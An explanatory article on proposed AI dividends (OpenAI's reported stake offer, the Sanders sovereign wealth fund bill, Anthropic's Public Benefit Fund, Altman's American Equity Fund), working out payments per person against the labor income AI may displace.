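# AI dividends per person compared with the labor income that AI may displace

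## What is an AI dividend, and what should it be compared with?

An AI dividend is a regular payment to the public from the profits of AI companies, mainly the frontier labs, which build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The money could come from shares that a public fund holds or from a levy. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and, since 1982, has sent residents a yearly check from the returns. Several American proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply this idea to AI. They differ in how the public would get its share and how large that share, the public stake, would be.

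The main argument for such a payment is that AI may move income from workers to the owners of companies. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, explains how in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Suppose a firm spends $60 on wages for every $40 on capital, and the relative price of capital then halves. At an elasticity of 1, the traditional assumption, the firm uses twice as much capital per worker at half the price, so the split stays at 60 to 40. At an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much capital per worker, so spending on capital doubles relative to wages and workers' share falls from 60% to 43%. At an elasticity below 1, cheaper capital increases workers'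 share.

Prakken argues that AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, and that this pushes the elasticity of substitution for the whole economy above 1 just as the price of running those agents falls fast. Someone who thinks AI will mostly complement workers can accept the same mathematics and expect no such shift.

### Stocks and flows

A stake in an AI company and a year's wages are different kinds of quantity, and most misleading comparisons between them come from overlooking this. A company's market capitalization is its share price times its number of shares, or what investors would pay today for all of its future payouts. It is a stock, meaning an amount of dollars at one moment. Profit, which is revenue minus costs, and wages are both flows, measured in dollars per year.

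If the public owned 10% of a hypothetical AI lab with a market capitalization of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion, or about $292 for each of the 342 million people in the United States. A government that sold the shares could pay everyone that amount once. If it kept the shares, it would receive 10% of whatever the lab distributed to shareholders. On distributions of $20 billion a year, that is $2 billion, or about $6 per resident per year. A fund could pay out more than $6 by selling some of its shares every year, but those payments would last only as long as the remaining shares kept gaining value.

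The lab's $1 trillion value is about 6% of the $15.7 trillion that American employees earned in 2025, but the two figures aren't comparable. The $1 trillion already counts every future year of the lab's payouts, while the $15.7 trillion is one year of earnings, and employees will earn a similar sum next year and the year after. One way to compare them fairly is to convert the wages to a present value using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future payment is marked down to give its value today. At 5%, $15.7 trillion a year forever, with no growth, is worth $15.7 trillion ÷ 0.05, or $314 trillion. The lab's value is about 0.3% of that.

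A government can share rent more easily than the rest of profit. Rent is profit above what is needed to keep capital and effort in a business. If investors have put $100 billion into a lab and would accept 10% a year, the lab must earn $10 billion a year to keep them. If it earns $30 billion, the other $20 billion is rent, and in principle the government could take all of it without driving anyone away.

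### The US base figures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. U.S. GDP averaged $30.9 trillion over the four quarters of 2025, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official quarterly series. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) gives an annual rate of $33.06 trillion for the third quarter of 2026, 6% more than a year before. GDP for 2025, the last complete year, was therefore about 7% below the latest annual rate.

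Compensation of employees is the official measure of what employees earn. It covers wages and benefits, including employer contributions to health insurance, pensions and Social Security. The St. Louis Fed, part of the US central bank, republishes the BEA's data on it. Its *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026) puts compensation at 50.9% of gross domestic income in 2025. Gross domestic income adds up the incomes that production generates, and it should nearly equal GDP because both measure the same output. Applying 50.9% to $30.9 trillion gives $15.7 trillion. By the second quarter of 2026, compensation had reached an annual rate of $16.35 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026).

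The amount per person depends on who is counted. The table divides both 2025 compensation and 1% of GDP ($309 billion) by four rounded counts of people. The 1% figure is a convenient unit for judging any proposed dividend.

| Divided among | Number | Compensation of employees, 2025 | 1% of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 342 million | $46,000 | $900 |
| Adults | 270 million | $58,000 | $1,140 |
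| Households | 133 million | $118,000 | $2,320 |
| Jobs | 160 million | $98,000 | $1,930 |

The $98,000 per job is a mean, which high earners pull up, and it includes benefits as well as pay. Wages and salaries alone were 42.0% of gross domestic income in 2025 in the St. Louis Fed series, or about $81,000 per job. The number of jobs is also uncertain. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* equates $2 trillion with $12,000 for each employed American, which implies about 167 million workers and lowers average compensation to $94,000. These differences matter little when dividends are a few hundred dollars. The choice between dividing by residents and dividing by jobs matters a good deal, since a person who loses a job loses something like $98,000 a year, not the $46,000 average per resident, which includes children and retirees.

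### Why published labor shares differ

The labor share is the part of national income or output paid to workers. Published figures for the United States range from just under 50% to about 60%, and nearly all of the spread comes from differences in what economists count as pay to workers and as total income or output.

The lowest figures for labor's share of income divide compensation of employees by gross domestic income. Axios, citing the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Greg Ip, gives 51.4% for the third quarter of 2025, down from 58% in 1980. The BEA has since revised its data, which is why the figure for 2025 as a whole is 50.9%. The share fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of income went to employees.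 The numerator leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, although the denominator includes their income. The denominator also includes sales taxes, tariffs and the wear on machines and buildings, which no one could receive as pay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a different ratio. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labor share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, and applies it to the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. The BLS credits the self-employed with an estimated wage, which raises the share. It excludes government, where pay makes up most of measured output, which lowers the share. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8%, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026).

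Prakken excludes production taxes from the denominator of labor's share because producers never receive that money and so cannot divide it between capital and labor. By this measure, labor's share in private nonfarm business fell from about 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. Economists who model growth and automation usually start with a similar share, 57% to 60%, because their models divide all income between labor and capital, with none set aside for taxes, and count part of the self-employed's income as labor income.

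An official series that puts the labor share at 49.6% is therefore not evidence that a forecast AI-driven fall "from 60% to 50%" has already happened. The starting and ending shares have to come from the same measure. The dollar value of a percentage point also depends on the measure. One point of gross domestic income is about $309 billion a year, and one point of the BLS measure is about three quarters of that.

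Whether AI has lowered labor's share of income so far is in dispute. With his tax correction, Prakken finds no decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, and he warns that the recent surge in customs duties distorts the uncorrected BLS figure. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom and come from older automation, cost discipline and capital spending. But Daco sees nothing to stop the share from dropping below 50% if the gains stay concentrated in a few firms. Axios lists weaker private-sector unions and foreign outsourcing among the older causes, and adds that inflation-adjusted median household income still rose 39% between 1984 and 2024, because a smaller share of a much larger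 economy can be worth more. The fall to 49.6% came after Prakken's data end, and tariffs may explain part of it. On present evidence, an AI dividend looks like insurance against a fall in labor's share that cannot yet be clearly attributed to AI from the national accounts.

Corporate profits, by contrast, have risen as a share of income. Before corporate income tax, they were $4.83 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, just under 15% of GDP, according to BEA's *Corporate Profits* (2026). After tax, they were $4.03 trillion in the third quarter, or 12.2% of GDP, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Profits After Tax* (2026). EconoTimes' figure of 13.37% uses a slightly different definition of earnings. If the public owned every American corporation and each paid out all its after-tax profit, the dividend would be about $11,800 per resident, a quarter of employee compensation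 per resident. The frontier labs earn only part of those profits. The comparison would shift if AI turned a lot of wages into profits, but the record since 1980 suggests that only part of what employees lose becomes corporate profit. On the Axios figures, employees' share of income fell by 6.6 percentage points while the share of corporate profits rose by 4.5, so about a third of the lost share went elsewhere.

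### The replacement rate

The replacement rate is the dividend a person receives divided by the labor income that person has lost. Written out:

replacement rate = (public stake × labs' distributed profits ÷ number of recipients) ÷ income lost per person who loses

Each term depends on something different:

- The public stake depends on what lawmakers can take or the labs will agree to give, and on how far later issues of new shares dilute it. For a levy, the tax rate on profits plays the same part.
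- Distributed profits depend on how much of AI's value the labs keep, and on how much of that they pay out instead of reinvesting.
- The number of recipients depends on whether the money goes to every resident, every adult, or only people who have lost work.
- Income lost depends on how far AI cuts pay and hours, and on what displaced workers earn in their next job.

Suppose the labs distributed $1 trillion a year, about a quarter of American corporations' current after-tax profits, and the public held a 10% stake. The public would receive $100 billion a year, or $292 per resident. Suppose also that AI had put 10 million people out of work, each of whom had cost an employer $98,000 a year. The replacement rate for each of them would be $292 ÷ $98,000, or 0.3%.

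Calculating from totals gives the same answer. The 10 million workers together lost $980 billion, and the $100 billion payout is about 10% of that. But those workers are only 2.9% of the population, so with equal payments they receive only 2.9% of the payout, and 2.9% of 10% is about 0.3%. In general, the replacement rate equals the fund's yearly payout as a fraction of all the income lost, times the fraction of recipients who lost it.

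The dividend would replace slightly more of the lost income if counted by household. An average household has about 2.6 members and would collect $750, or 0.8% of one lost job's compensation. Paying only the 10 million displaced workers would raise the share to 10%, or $10,000 each, but would require identifying them.

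## What would the current proposals pay per person?

The proposals for a public stake range from 5% of one company to 50% of an industry. The government could pay out any of these stakes as a one-off sum per person or as a smaller yearly payment. A convenient benchmark for the yearly payment is 5% of the stake's value, the rate Senator Bernie Sanders proposes for his AI fund and about the rate Alaska draws from its oil fund. The frontier labs don't yet produce the cash for such a payout.

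### OpenAI's reported 5% stake

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Sanders copied the paper's main promise into the findings of his Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which say that every citizen, including people who own no shares today, would get "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". That wording could describe a payment of almost any size.

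In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so this estimate uses the $852 billion valuation from its last funding round, in March 2026 (Your AI Reference, 2026). A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $125 per resident, $158 per adult or $320 per household. Average compensation for a full-time job is about $47 an hour, so $125 is less than three hours' pay. If a public fund kept the stake and sold 5% of it each year, the first year's payment would be about $6 per resident.

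OpenAI's March valuation may now be too low. Anthropic's value rose by about 55% between its May funding round and its stock market listing in November, and the same rise at OpenAI would lift the one-off sum to $194 per resident. Supporters of public stakes can also cite Intel, whose shares, Axios reported, had gained nearly 400% since the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker in August 2025. If OpenAI's value rose fivefold, to $4.3 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $213 billion, or $623 per resident.

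OpenAI also hopes that other labs will give up a similar stake. Five percent of Anthropic, at its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, would add $75 billion and bring the combined one-off sum to $344 per resident. Axios mentions the option of putting the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the federal government set up for children. OpenAI's stake alone would be worth about $590 per child if it were divided among the 72 million Americans under 18.

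Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt. The arithmetic doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, but it does support the complaint that the benefit to each person would be small.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced his bill on June 18, 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) and fill it with shares in AI companies through a one-time tax that the companies pay in their own stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own 50% of the company. The company would pay no cash and lose no assets, so its total value need not change, but each existing share would represent half as large a stake in it.

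Later share issues couldn't shrink the public's half, because whenever a covered company issued stock to investors or employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number of new shares. This would make raising money more expensive. A lab selling $122 billion of stock, as OpenAI did in March, would have to give the Treasury one share for every share it sold, and investors, expecting this, would pay less per share.

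The tax would apply to many companies besides the frontier labs. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, from chips and other hardware for those data centers, from advanced robotics, or from developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that also has other businesses would have to split them off, and the public would receive half of only the AI business.

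Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average month-end value, minus running costs. The bill allows direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing, and Congress would decide how to divide the money among them. Any figure for a yearly check is therefore an estimate of what the fund could pay, and nobody would have a legal right to that amount.

The estimate comes from the bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which puts the fund at $7 trillion and the first payments at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The division is correct:

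$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year

$350 billion ÷ 342 million residents = $1,023 each

Employees earned $15.7 trillion in 2025, so $350 billion is about 2.2% of their compensation. A household of average size would receive about $2,600 a year. A worker who lost a job with average compensation of $98,000 would recover about 1% of that from their own payment. The fund would still be almost half as large as all the world's existing sovereign wealth funds combined, which total just over $15 trillion according to the summary.

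### Which companies make up the $14 trillion?

If half the value of the covered companies is $7 trillion, together they are worth $14 trillion. The summary doesn't list the companies, but the two largest independent labs make up only 13% of that total. When Sanders introduced the bill, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and Anthropic (2026) had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, for a combined $1.8 trillion.

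Under the bill's definitions, most of the other $12 trillion must come from chipmakers and cloud companies. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that train and run AI models, passed $5 trillion in market capitalization in October 2025. That would leave around $7 trillion for other chipmakers, robotics firms, and the AI businesses of companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. This breakdown is an inference. The Treasury would decide how much of Microsoft or Alphabet counts as an AI business, and its decision could move the estimate by trillions of dollars either way.

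The labs alone would support a much smaller payment. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic was worth $909 billion at the June valuations, and 5% of that is $45 billion a year, or $133 per resident. Anthropic's listing raises the payment to $172 per resident a year, since the public's half would be worth $1.18 trillion with Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI still at $852 billion.

Two other frontier labs, Google DeepMind and xAI, belong to larger companies and have no market price of their own. If each were worth as much as Anthropic, the yearly payment from all four would be about $390 per person.

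The $1,000 check depends mainly on companies that sell to the labs or compete with them while earning most of their money elsewhere. Including these companies makes the fund larger, but it spreads the risk less than adding unrelated companies would. Nvidia's value depends on investors expecting AI developers to keep buying chips. If the labs didn't earn enough to pay for them, chip and cloud valuations would probably fall along with the labs'.

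### Could the companies pay 5% a year?

A company pays the same dividend on every share, so it can't pay the public without paying its other owners too. For the fund to collect $350 billion in dividends, the covered companies would have to distribute $700 billion. That's about 17% of the after-tax profits of all American corporations at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

Actual dividends are much lower. In 2025 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, had a dividend yield (yearly dividends as a percentage of share price) of about 1.2%. At that yield, a $7 trillion fund would collect $84 billion a year, or $246 per resident. AI companies tend to pay less than average. Nvidia paid four cents a share in 2025, when its shares cost well over $100. Half of Nvidia's total dividends that year would have come to about $1.40 per American.

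OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends and have no profits to pay them from. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) calls this the "one big hiccup" in the plan. Anthropic's loss for 2026 exceeds $80 billion, according to *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026). A reported loss can include charges that use no cash, such as pay in shares, so the company may be spending less than that figure suggests. But a lab that is losing money and still building data centers has little reason to pay cash to its shareholders.

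When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies never made a profit, he said Americans couldn't lose money because the government would get the stock without buying it. His answer addresses the risk of losses but not where the money for the checks would come from.

The bill would give the public half of every class of shares, including any class with extra votes, and as many board seats as those votes could win. The public's representatives could press for bigger dividends. But a company that paid out more would have less to invest, and much of the shares' value comes from the hope that this investment will produce growth.

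The fund could also sell shares. The bill provides that no payout shall require a sale, which doesn't clearly forbid one, though its designers evidently wanted to preserve the stake. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years. The yearly payment would hold steady only if share prices rose a little over 5% a year, and prices would have to rise faster for the payment to keep up with wages.

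Many companies return cash by buying back shares instead of paying dividends. A fund that never sold its shares would get no cash from a buyback but would own a slightly larger part of the company.

The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that the tax wouldn't reduce what the companies are worth, but investors might disagree. The public's board members would have to promote worker welfare, safety, competition and environmental goals, and the bill would protect them when these goals conflict with the company's financial interests. Supporters may think safer AI is worth a smaller dividend. If the companies lost 30% of their value, the check would fall from $1,023 to $716. Critics also object to the government's role itself. Axios reports the concern that it would give officials a financial interest in decisions about releasing a lab's models, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI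 sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want the state as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

Sanders had no official cosponsors at the launch, and Munis judged the bill unlikely to become law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should own shares in AI companies, but said he couldn't support a 50% stake.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

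Anthropic announced a fund of its own on October 18, 2026, a month before the company's listing. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above "a set baseline".

Anthropic hasn't promised a universal dividend. It "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", and it mentions workers who lose out to AI as one possible focus. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public has no votes in it and no claim on its money. Anthropic's other shareholders give up nothing until the fund sells or donates the shares it holds.

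Stockholders still had to approve the plan on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), and Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund. Canelakes' *Voluntary, revocable* (2026) reported on November 23 that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, shows that it contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. The transfer suggests that stockholders approved the plan, though Canelakes doesn't mention a vote. Anthropic has given no timetable for spending the money.

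At that day's closing price of $87.64, the fund's shares were worth $74 billion, or $217 per resident. Selling 5% of them each year would yield about $11 per resident. If the whole fund went only to 10 million displaced workers, each would receive a single payment of about $7,400, or roughly four weeks of average compensation.

The fund also holds slightly less than 5% of Anthropic. The 5% refers to Anthropic's fully diluted shares on June 30, a count that includes shares the company could still issue, such as employee options. Anthropic then sold 1.127 billion shares in the listing at $83 each. At that price, a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18.1 billion shares, of which the fund holds 4.7%.

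The fund's long-run size depends on the 2% steps, but Anthropic's wording doesn't specify whether each step requires a 50% rise from the original price or from the previous step. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the next step would come at $124.50. The one after that would come at $166 if the rises are measured from the original price, or at $186.75 if they are measured from the previous step.

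The gap between these readings grows with the company's value. Suppose Anthropic's share price doubled to $166, valuing the company at about $3 trillion, and the board added every step it could. The fund would hold 9%, worth $789 per resident, if steps are counted from the original baseline, and 7%, worth $614, under the compounding rule.

If the price instead rose tenfold, to $830, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion. Counting from the original baseline, there would have been 18 steps, so the fund would hold 41% of the company, worth about $18,000 per resident. The compounding rule would allow only five steps, for a stake of 15%, worth about $6,600 per resident. A 5% yearly payout would give each resident $900 a year in the first case and $330 in the second. Dilution, which these figures ignore, would lower both amounts.

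It is also unclear whether "the company's value" means its share price or its total valuation, which can rise just because the company sells more shares. The announcement leaves open whether the board can later take a step it has declined. Anthropic said it would disclose more about the milestones in the coming months. The fund so far holds only the original 846.8 million shares, and the board may decline every step.

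Using TechCrunch's estimate, Canelakes values the public fund, the shares pledged by Anthropic's employees and the company's matching gifts at about $136 billion at the offer price. The seven cofounders have also pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at that price, though the S-1 describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. If all of this were divided equally among residents, each would receive a one-time payment of $725.

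### Two days of pay

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026), the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis concluded that Musk's gift and Anthropic's fund together equal about two days of American pay.

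The calculation is about right. Compensation was $15.7 trillion in 2025, or $43 billion per calendar day. Musk's gift of 72 million shares is worth $10.5 billion at the $146.03 price that Diamandis used. Anthropic's 846.8 million shares were worth $74.2 billion on November 23, slightly less than Diamandis's figure of $75 billion. Together, the gifts total $84.7 billion, or 1.97 days of compensation. Dividing compensation by 260 working days instead gives $60 billion a day, so the gifts would cover about 1.4 working days.

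This comparison measures a one-time gift against a fixed period, so it doesn't confuse a stock with a flow. It doesn't account for who gets the money or when they can use it, though. Musk's shares would go only to children, and the rules for Trump Accounts lock donated shares for five years or until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, whichever comes first.

Diamandis still favors such gifts. He argues that people spend a paycheck while shares compound, so it's better to hand out ownership than cash. If a SpaceX share gained 7% a year after inflation, roughly the long-run average for American stocks, a newborn's share would be worth about $460 in today's money 17 years later. Musk called the gift "the first of many", and if he gave every child another share each year, 17 shares would then be worth about $7,800. That would be useful to an 18-year-old, but it's only about a month's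 average compensation. A single share would have to grow 670-fold in value to equal a year's average compensation.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

Five years before OpenAI's reported offer, Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposed a far bigger program, an American Equity Fund that would pay every citizen over 18 about $13,500 a year within a decade. The government would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash equally.

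Altman started from $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of land, and assumed that both would double in ten years:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 = $160 trillion

$160 trillion × 2.5% = $4 trillion a year

$4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $16,000 each

The essay's figure of $13,500 is lower because Altman allowed for the tax reducing the value of what it taxed. Paying 250 million adults $13,500 each would take $3.4 trillion a year. At a 2.5% rate, that requires a tax base of $135 trillion, which is 16% less than the $160 trillion before the allowance.

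The Sanders payment works out to the same rate as Altman's tax, since a 5% payout on a 50% stake is 2.5% of the companies' value each year. Altman's dividend is ten times larger per adult almost entirely because his base was $135 trillion of large companies and land, compared with $14 trillion of AI companies for Sanders. Altman's plan also assumed a decade of growth that hadn't happened yet. If his 2.5% tax applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic at their latest valuations, it would raise $59 billion a year, or $218 per adult.

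A tax paid in shares has an advantage over the Sanders design because it doesn't depend on dividends, since a company can issue stock even when it makes no profit. But recipients who wanted cash would have to find buyers, and with hundreds of millions of people receiving new stock every year, many would be selling at the same time.

### Why Alaska and Norway can pay more

Supporters of AI dividends often cite Alaska's Permanent Fund, which held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, or about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Anthropic's fund is worth about four-fifths of Alaska's total, which comes to $217 per American.

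Alaska's dividend for 2026 was $1,200, about 1% of each resident's share of the fund. The state draws about 5% of the fund's multi-year average value each year and spends most of that on public services. The dividend varies widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill. Alaska's legislature decides how much goes to residents, and Congress would have the same power over Sanders's fund. If Congress divided the money as Alaska does, the $1,000 check from Sanders's fund would shrink to about $200, and the rest would pay for public services.

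Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund worth over $390,000 per citizen. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year through its ordinary budget rather than send out checks. That comes to about $11,700 per citizen in services or lower taxes.

These sums are possible because Alaska and Norway sell oil to the whole world and divide the revenue among few people. If Alaskans alone owned the 5% of OpenAI that the company may give the federal government, each person's stake would be worth about $57,600. Divided among all Americans, Norway's entire fund would be worth about $6,400 per person and Alaska's about $270.

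A U.S. fund would need $42 trillion to match the $124,000 per resident in Alaska's fund. That is three times the value of all the companies in the Sanders estimate, so even full public ownership of them would provide only about a third of the amount. Matching Norway's fund would take $133 trillion, over four times yearly U.S. GDP.

Both oil funds took decades to build. Alaska's first deposit, about 50 years ago, was $734,000. Both funds spread their money across many industries and countries, so a collapse in one industry would do limited damage. An AI fund could do this too by replacing some of its AI stocks with others, but it would then give people less protection if AI companies captured a growing share of income.

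### The proposals side by side

The yearly figures in the table assume a payout of 5% of the stake's value, except for Altman's plan, which has its own formula. Because OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, a fund that held only their shares would have to sell some every year to make these payments. The Anthropic row assumes equal division, which the company hasn't proposed.

| Proposal | Stake | Value of the stake | One-off sum per resident | Yearly sum per resident |
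|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer (2026) | 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| Sanders bill, official estimate (2026) | 50% of about $14 trillion of AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |
| Sanders bill, OpenAI and Anthropic only | 50% of the two labs | $1.18 trillion | $3,440 | $172 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (2026) | 846.8 million shares, just under 5% | $74 billion | $217 | $11 |
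| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | 2.5% of large companies and land, every year | $3.4 trillion a year | None, since the tax recurs | $13,500 per adult |

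## What future profits does a lab's market value stand for?

The last section calculated each payment per person from a market value, such as the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. Investors pay that much for a company that distributes nothing because they expect it to distribute a lot later. Two formulas convert the market value into those expected payouts, and so into what a public stake could eventually pay each person.

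### From future payouts to a price

A payment of $100 due in one year is worth less than $100 today, because money invested today would earn a return. If investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk, they will pay $90.91 today for that payment, since $90.91 grows to $100 in a year. They will pay $38.55 for $100 due in ten years and $14.86 for $100 due in twenty. A payment due in t years is worth the payment ÷ (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate, 10% in this example.

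A share entitles its owner to a long series of payments, so a company's value is the sum of all of them:

value = payout in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + payout in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + payout in year 3 ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

If the payouts grow at a steady rate g, each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). The terms shrink as long as g is smaller than r, and the endless sum comes to something simple:

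value = next year's payout ÷ (r − g)

At a 10% discount rate, a company that will pay out $10 billion next year and 3% more every year after that is worth $10 billion ÷ 0.07, or $143 billion. Owners who buy at that price earn 10% a year, 7% from the payout and 3% from the company's value, which rises along with the payouts.

Anthropic pays nothing yet, which adds a step. Suppose its payouts start after ten years, so that the first arrives at the end of year 11. The steady-growth formula then gives the company's value at the end of year 10, and discounting that for ten years gives its value now:

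value today = first payout ÷ (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)^10

### Two valuations from one closing price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's market value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The closing price was the same, so the two figures must use different numbers of shares. Dividing by that price gives 18.0 billion shares for the higher figure and 13.4 billion for the lower.

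The lower number counts only shares that already exist. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes its share counts from Anthropic's November 10 prospectus, which lists 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering. Anthropic later enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 1.127 billion. If nearly all the extra shares were newly issued, the total rises to 13.4 billion, which matches the $1.3 trillion valuation.

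The higher number is the fully diluted count, which also includes 1.77 billion shares that employees and others can buy with options and 1.07 billion restricted shares that employees will receive over time. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported the same gap before the listing. At $78 a share, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion fully diluted and closer to $1 trillion without options and restricted shares.

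Options and restricted stock bring the total to about 16.2 billion shares, which leaves 1.8 billion unexplained. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may account for 847 million of them, since companies usually leave shares held by their own subsidiaries out of their count of outstanding shares. The rest could include shares from a $26 billion private sale to business partners and shares set aside for future employees.

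The fully diluted figure is better for judging a public stake, because most of those promised shares will exist long before Anthropic pays a dividend. It overstates the company's value a little, since people who exercise options pay Anthropic for their shares. Using $1.3 trillion instead would cut the implied payouts below by about a quarter.

### The payouts behind $1.75 trillion

At a 10% discount rate, investors who receive nothing for ten years need their holding to multiply by 1.10^10, or 2.59. A company worth $1.75 trillion today must be worth $4.54 trillion at the end of year 10. If payouts then grow 3% a year, the first year's payout must be 7% of that, or $318 billion. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher rate. The revenue column assumes that 30% of revenue reaches shareholders, roughly the net margin of the most profitable large technology companies.

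| Discount rate | First payout, in year 11 | As a share of 2025 GDP | Revenue needed | 5% stake, per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $138 billion | 0.4% | $460 billion | $20 |
| 10% | $318 billion | 1.0% | $1.06 trillion | $46 |
| 15% | $850 billion | 2.7% | $2.83 trillion | $124 |

US stocks have returned about 10% a year over the past century before inflation, so 10% is a natural middle case. Investors usually want more from a young company with uncertain profits. Even at 15%, the $124 payment would start around 2037, in that year's dollars. If GDP grows 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, it will reach about $51 trillion by then, and the three payouts would be 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.7% of it.

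A higher discount rate lowers the value of a given set of payouts and, by the same equation, raises the payouts that a given price implies. A stream of payouts that starts at $318 billion is worth $4.04 trillion today at 7%, $1.75 trillion at 10% and $654 billion at 15%. For the same price, investors who want 15% a year need larger payouts because their money must quadruple in ten years, while investors content with 7% need it only to double.

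For the same reason, the public is equally rich today in all three rows. A 5% stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion is worth $87.5 billion, or $256 per resident, whichever rate is right. A person who gets $124 a year in the bottom row has waited as long as one who gets $20. The payments are larger because investors demanded a higher return for the wait and the risk.

At a 10% discount rate, the first payout falls from $318 billion to $197 billion if payouts start after five years, and to $227 billion if they start after ten but then grow 5% a year. Profits would have to be higher than payouts, since a growing company reinvests part of what it earns. If Anthropic reinvested a fifth of its profits, a $318 billion payout would require $397 billion of profit.

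The share price is volatile. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares touched $73.85 in the week after the listing and closed at $106.45 on November 30. Over those few days, the first payout implied at 10% rose from $242 billion to $348 billion. Nobody learned anything in that time that could change Anthropic's profits in 2037 by $100 billion a year, so part of the rise must come from changes in investors' mood or in the return they require.

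### How far Anthropic is from those profits

In its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Most of that loss arose because Anthropic's shares became more valuable. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Excluding that item, share-based pay and a few other charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, according to Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings.

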